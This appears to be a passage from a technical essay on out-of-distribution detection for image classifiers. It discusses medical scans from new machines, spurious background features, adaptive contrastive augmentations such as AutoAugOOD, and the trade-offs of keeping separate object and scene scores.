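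So the judgement in the CADet paper looks wrong for a detector that monitors the whole driving system. The paper names driving and medical analysis as areas where unexpected inputs can have dire consequences. Still, if the car could handle most new landscapes, flagging every one would cause many needless alarms. Hodge and colleagues also distinguish the design domain from the part of it that the model has learned well. A road can be unfamiliar to the model and still lie within the conditions the engineers meant to cover. Their paper is a review and doesn't measure how often a new landscape causes mistakes.

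### Scans from a new machine

In a medical test, Yang, Zhou and Liu trained a network to recognise COVID-19 from about 4,900 chest X-rays from one source. They counted 375 chest X-rays from two other sources as familiar, because a diagnostic system should work across hospitals and machines. They used bone X-rays and CT scans as near-OOD images. FPR95 on the near-OOD images averaged 98.4% for confidence, 99.7% for Mahalanobis distance and 69.7% for the energy score, but only 8.4% for SEM.

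A detector is of little use if it can't distinguish a chest X-ray taken at another hospital from a picture of a hand, so the detection results are good evidence for tolerating some shifts. But they don't show whether the network diagnosed the outside scans correctly. All 375 of those scans came from patients with COVID-19, so they also can't show what happens with healthy lungs on a new machine. If the network's diagnoses of outside scans are unreliable, accepting the scans is a mistake even though the disease is a known class.

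Li and colleagues would often prefer a model that handles images from other hospitals to one that only flags them, and they show that the two aims can conflict. They trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with *outlier exposure*, which teaches a model to be uncertain about a separate set of OOD images. This improved detection of most kinds of new object but cut accuracy on familiar objects under changed conditions by more than 10%.

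A hospital may be able to identify a new machine from the scan's metadata alone, since this can record the device and site. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, therefore focus on changes that the metadata doesn't record, such as ink marks on photographs of skin. They count these changes as OOD because the changes can make a classifier less accurate, even though the disease classes stay the same. They also argue that nobody can fix an absolute boundary for OOD in advance.

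In a test of 40 detection methods, most were worse at detecting marks that looked unlike the part of the image the classifier relies on. With a classifier for reddish skin lesions, the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black ink. So some detectors already miss changes away from the object, even without being trained to ignore them.

A new machine also differs from a new landscape because it can alter the contrast or noise of the lungs themselves. Background swapping keeps the object's pixels, so an encoder trained that way might still detect the change. The colour changes in ordinary contrastive training are more likely to make an encoder miss it. The drawback that Guille-Escuret and colleagues accept is therefore probably smaller for scans than for driving.

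### What unlabelled photographs cannot settle

Even a designer who knows which changes matter has to convey this to the detector somehow. If every training photograph shows a bird on water, at least three rules fit all of them:

| Rule for "familiar" | Training photographs | Duck on a forest path | Boat on a lake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a bird | Accepts all | Accept | Flag |
| Contains water | Accepts all | Flag | Accept |
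| Contains a bird on water | Accepts all | Flag | Flag |

More photographs of the same kind don't help to choose between the three rules, because each new one fits all three. Contrastive training may favour one rule, but only because of its augmentations and its bias towards simple features.

A few exceptions may not be enough either. If 5% of the birds are on land, the first rule fits the data better than the other two. But a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images can still reject every one of those birds.

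Li and colleagues found a similar problem in real encoders. They restricted Mahalanobis distance to the main directions of variation that best separated ImageNet from a particular OOD set. This raised AUROC by more than 10 points on average, but choosing the directions required the OOD images. Directions chosen for one OOD set also made detection of others worse, so no choice based on ImageNet alone could have been best for all of them. Their encoders mostly learned from labels, and an encoder trained without labels has even less information to guide the choice. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) similarly proves that no guarantee of successful detection holds for every possible distribution, so any guarantee needs assumptions about the familiar and OOD data.

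### Where the missing information can come from

One reply is that nobody trains a detector on unlabelled photographs alone. Augmentations, labels and pretraining all add information. An augmentation used to make positives trains the model to ignore a change, while one used to make negatives, like CSI's rotations, trains it to notice the change. But a person chooses the augmentation in both cases.

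Mirzaei, Nafez and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Novelty Detection Through Adaptive Contrastive Learning*, automate part of that choice. Their program, AutoAugOOD, works as follows:

1. It applies each candidate alteration, such as rotation or cutting and pasting a patch, to the familiar images.
2. A pretrained network turns the original and altered images into features, which the program reduces to one number per image.
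3. It measures how much the distribution of these numbers differs between original and altered images.
4. During training, it makes negatives with randomly chosen alterations, favouring those with the largest differences.

The best alteration depends on the images. Rotation makes a car look wrong, for example, but may leave a bottle looking normal. On photographs of industrial products, AUROC was 64.3% with rotation alone, 95.0% with cut-and-paste alone and 95.9% with the adaptive choice. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 87.9%, 83.9% and 96.9%, in the same order.

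This doesn't settle what to do about backgrounds, because the choice depends on the pretrained network that measures difference as well as on the familiar images. The rule also favours large changes, whether or not they matter for the task. If background swapping were one of the candidates and changed the features a lot, the program would use it to make negatives. The detector would then learn to flag mallards in new places, which an object detector shouldn't do.

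Setting labels, as in Red PANDA and Stylist, are more explicit because someone names the attribute to ignore. Class labels help less than one might expect. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2024) prove in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* that a fully trained linear classifier responds only to directions in which the class averages differ. They conclude that an object classifier learns to disregard the background, but this requires the classes to have similar backgrounds.

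In the earlier encoder with one entry for the bird and one for the background, waterbirds average (1, 1) and landbirds average (−1, −1) if every training bird is on its usual background. These averages differ only along the direction (1, 1), so the classifier uses the sum of the two entries. A waterbird on land, (1, −1), has a sum of 0, while a boat on water, (0, 1), has a sum of 1. The classifier therefore scores the boat as more like a waterbird than the actual waterbird, because the training labels did not separate the bird from the water.

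General pretraining gives a model features for many objects and scenes, which may be why DINOv2 rejected birdless scenes so well, but it doesn't determine which of those features a detector should use. Li and colleagues tested a large DINOv2 on a difficult set of images outside ImageNet's classes. Even a classifier trained on features from both the familiar and the OOD images had an AUROC below 95%. The best ordinary detection score did considerably worse, and choosing the right features for Mahalanobis distance recovered much of the difference.

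A system could instead keep separate scores for the object and the scene, so that its designers can decide how to respond to each. A car might brake for an unknown object but only slow down in an unfamiliar landscape. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) makes a similar case for identifying the kind of shift, because different shifts carry different risks and call for different responses.

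Two scores also mean two chances of a false alarm. If each score accepts 95% of familiar images and their errors are independent, only about 90% pass both. To keep the total at 95%, each score has to accept about 97.5%, which requires lower thresholds that let more OOD images through.
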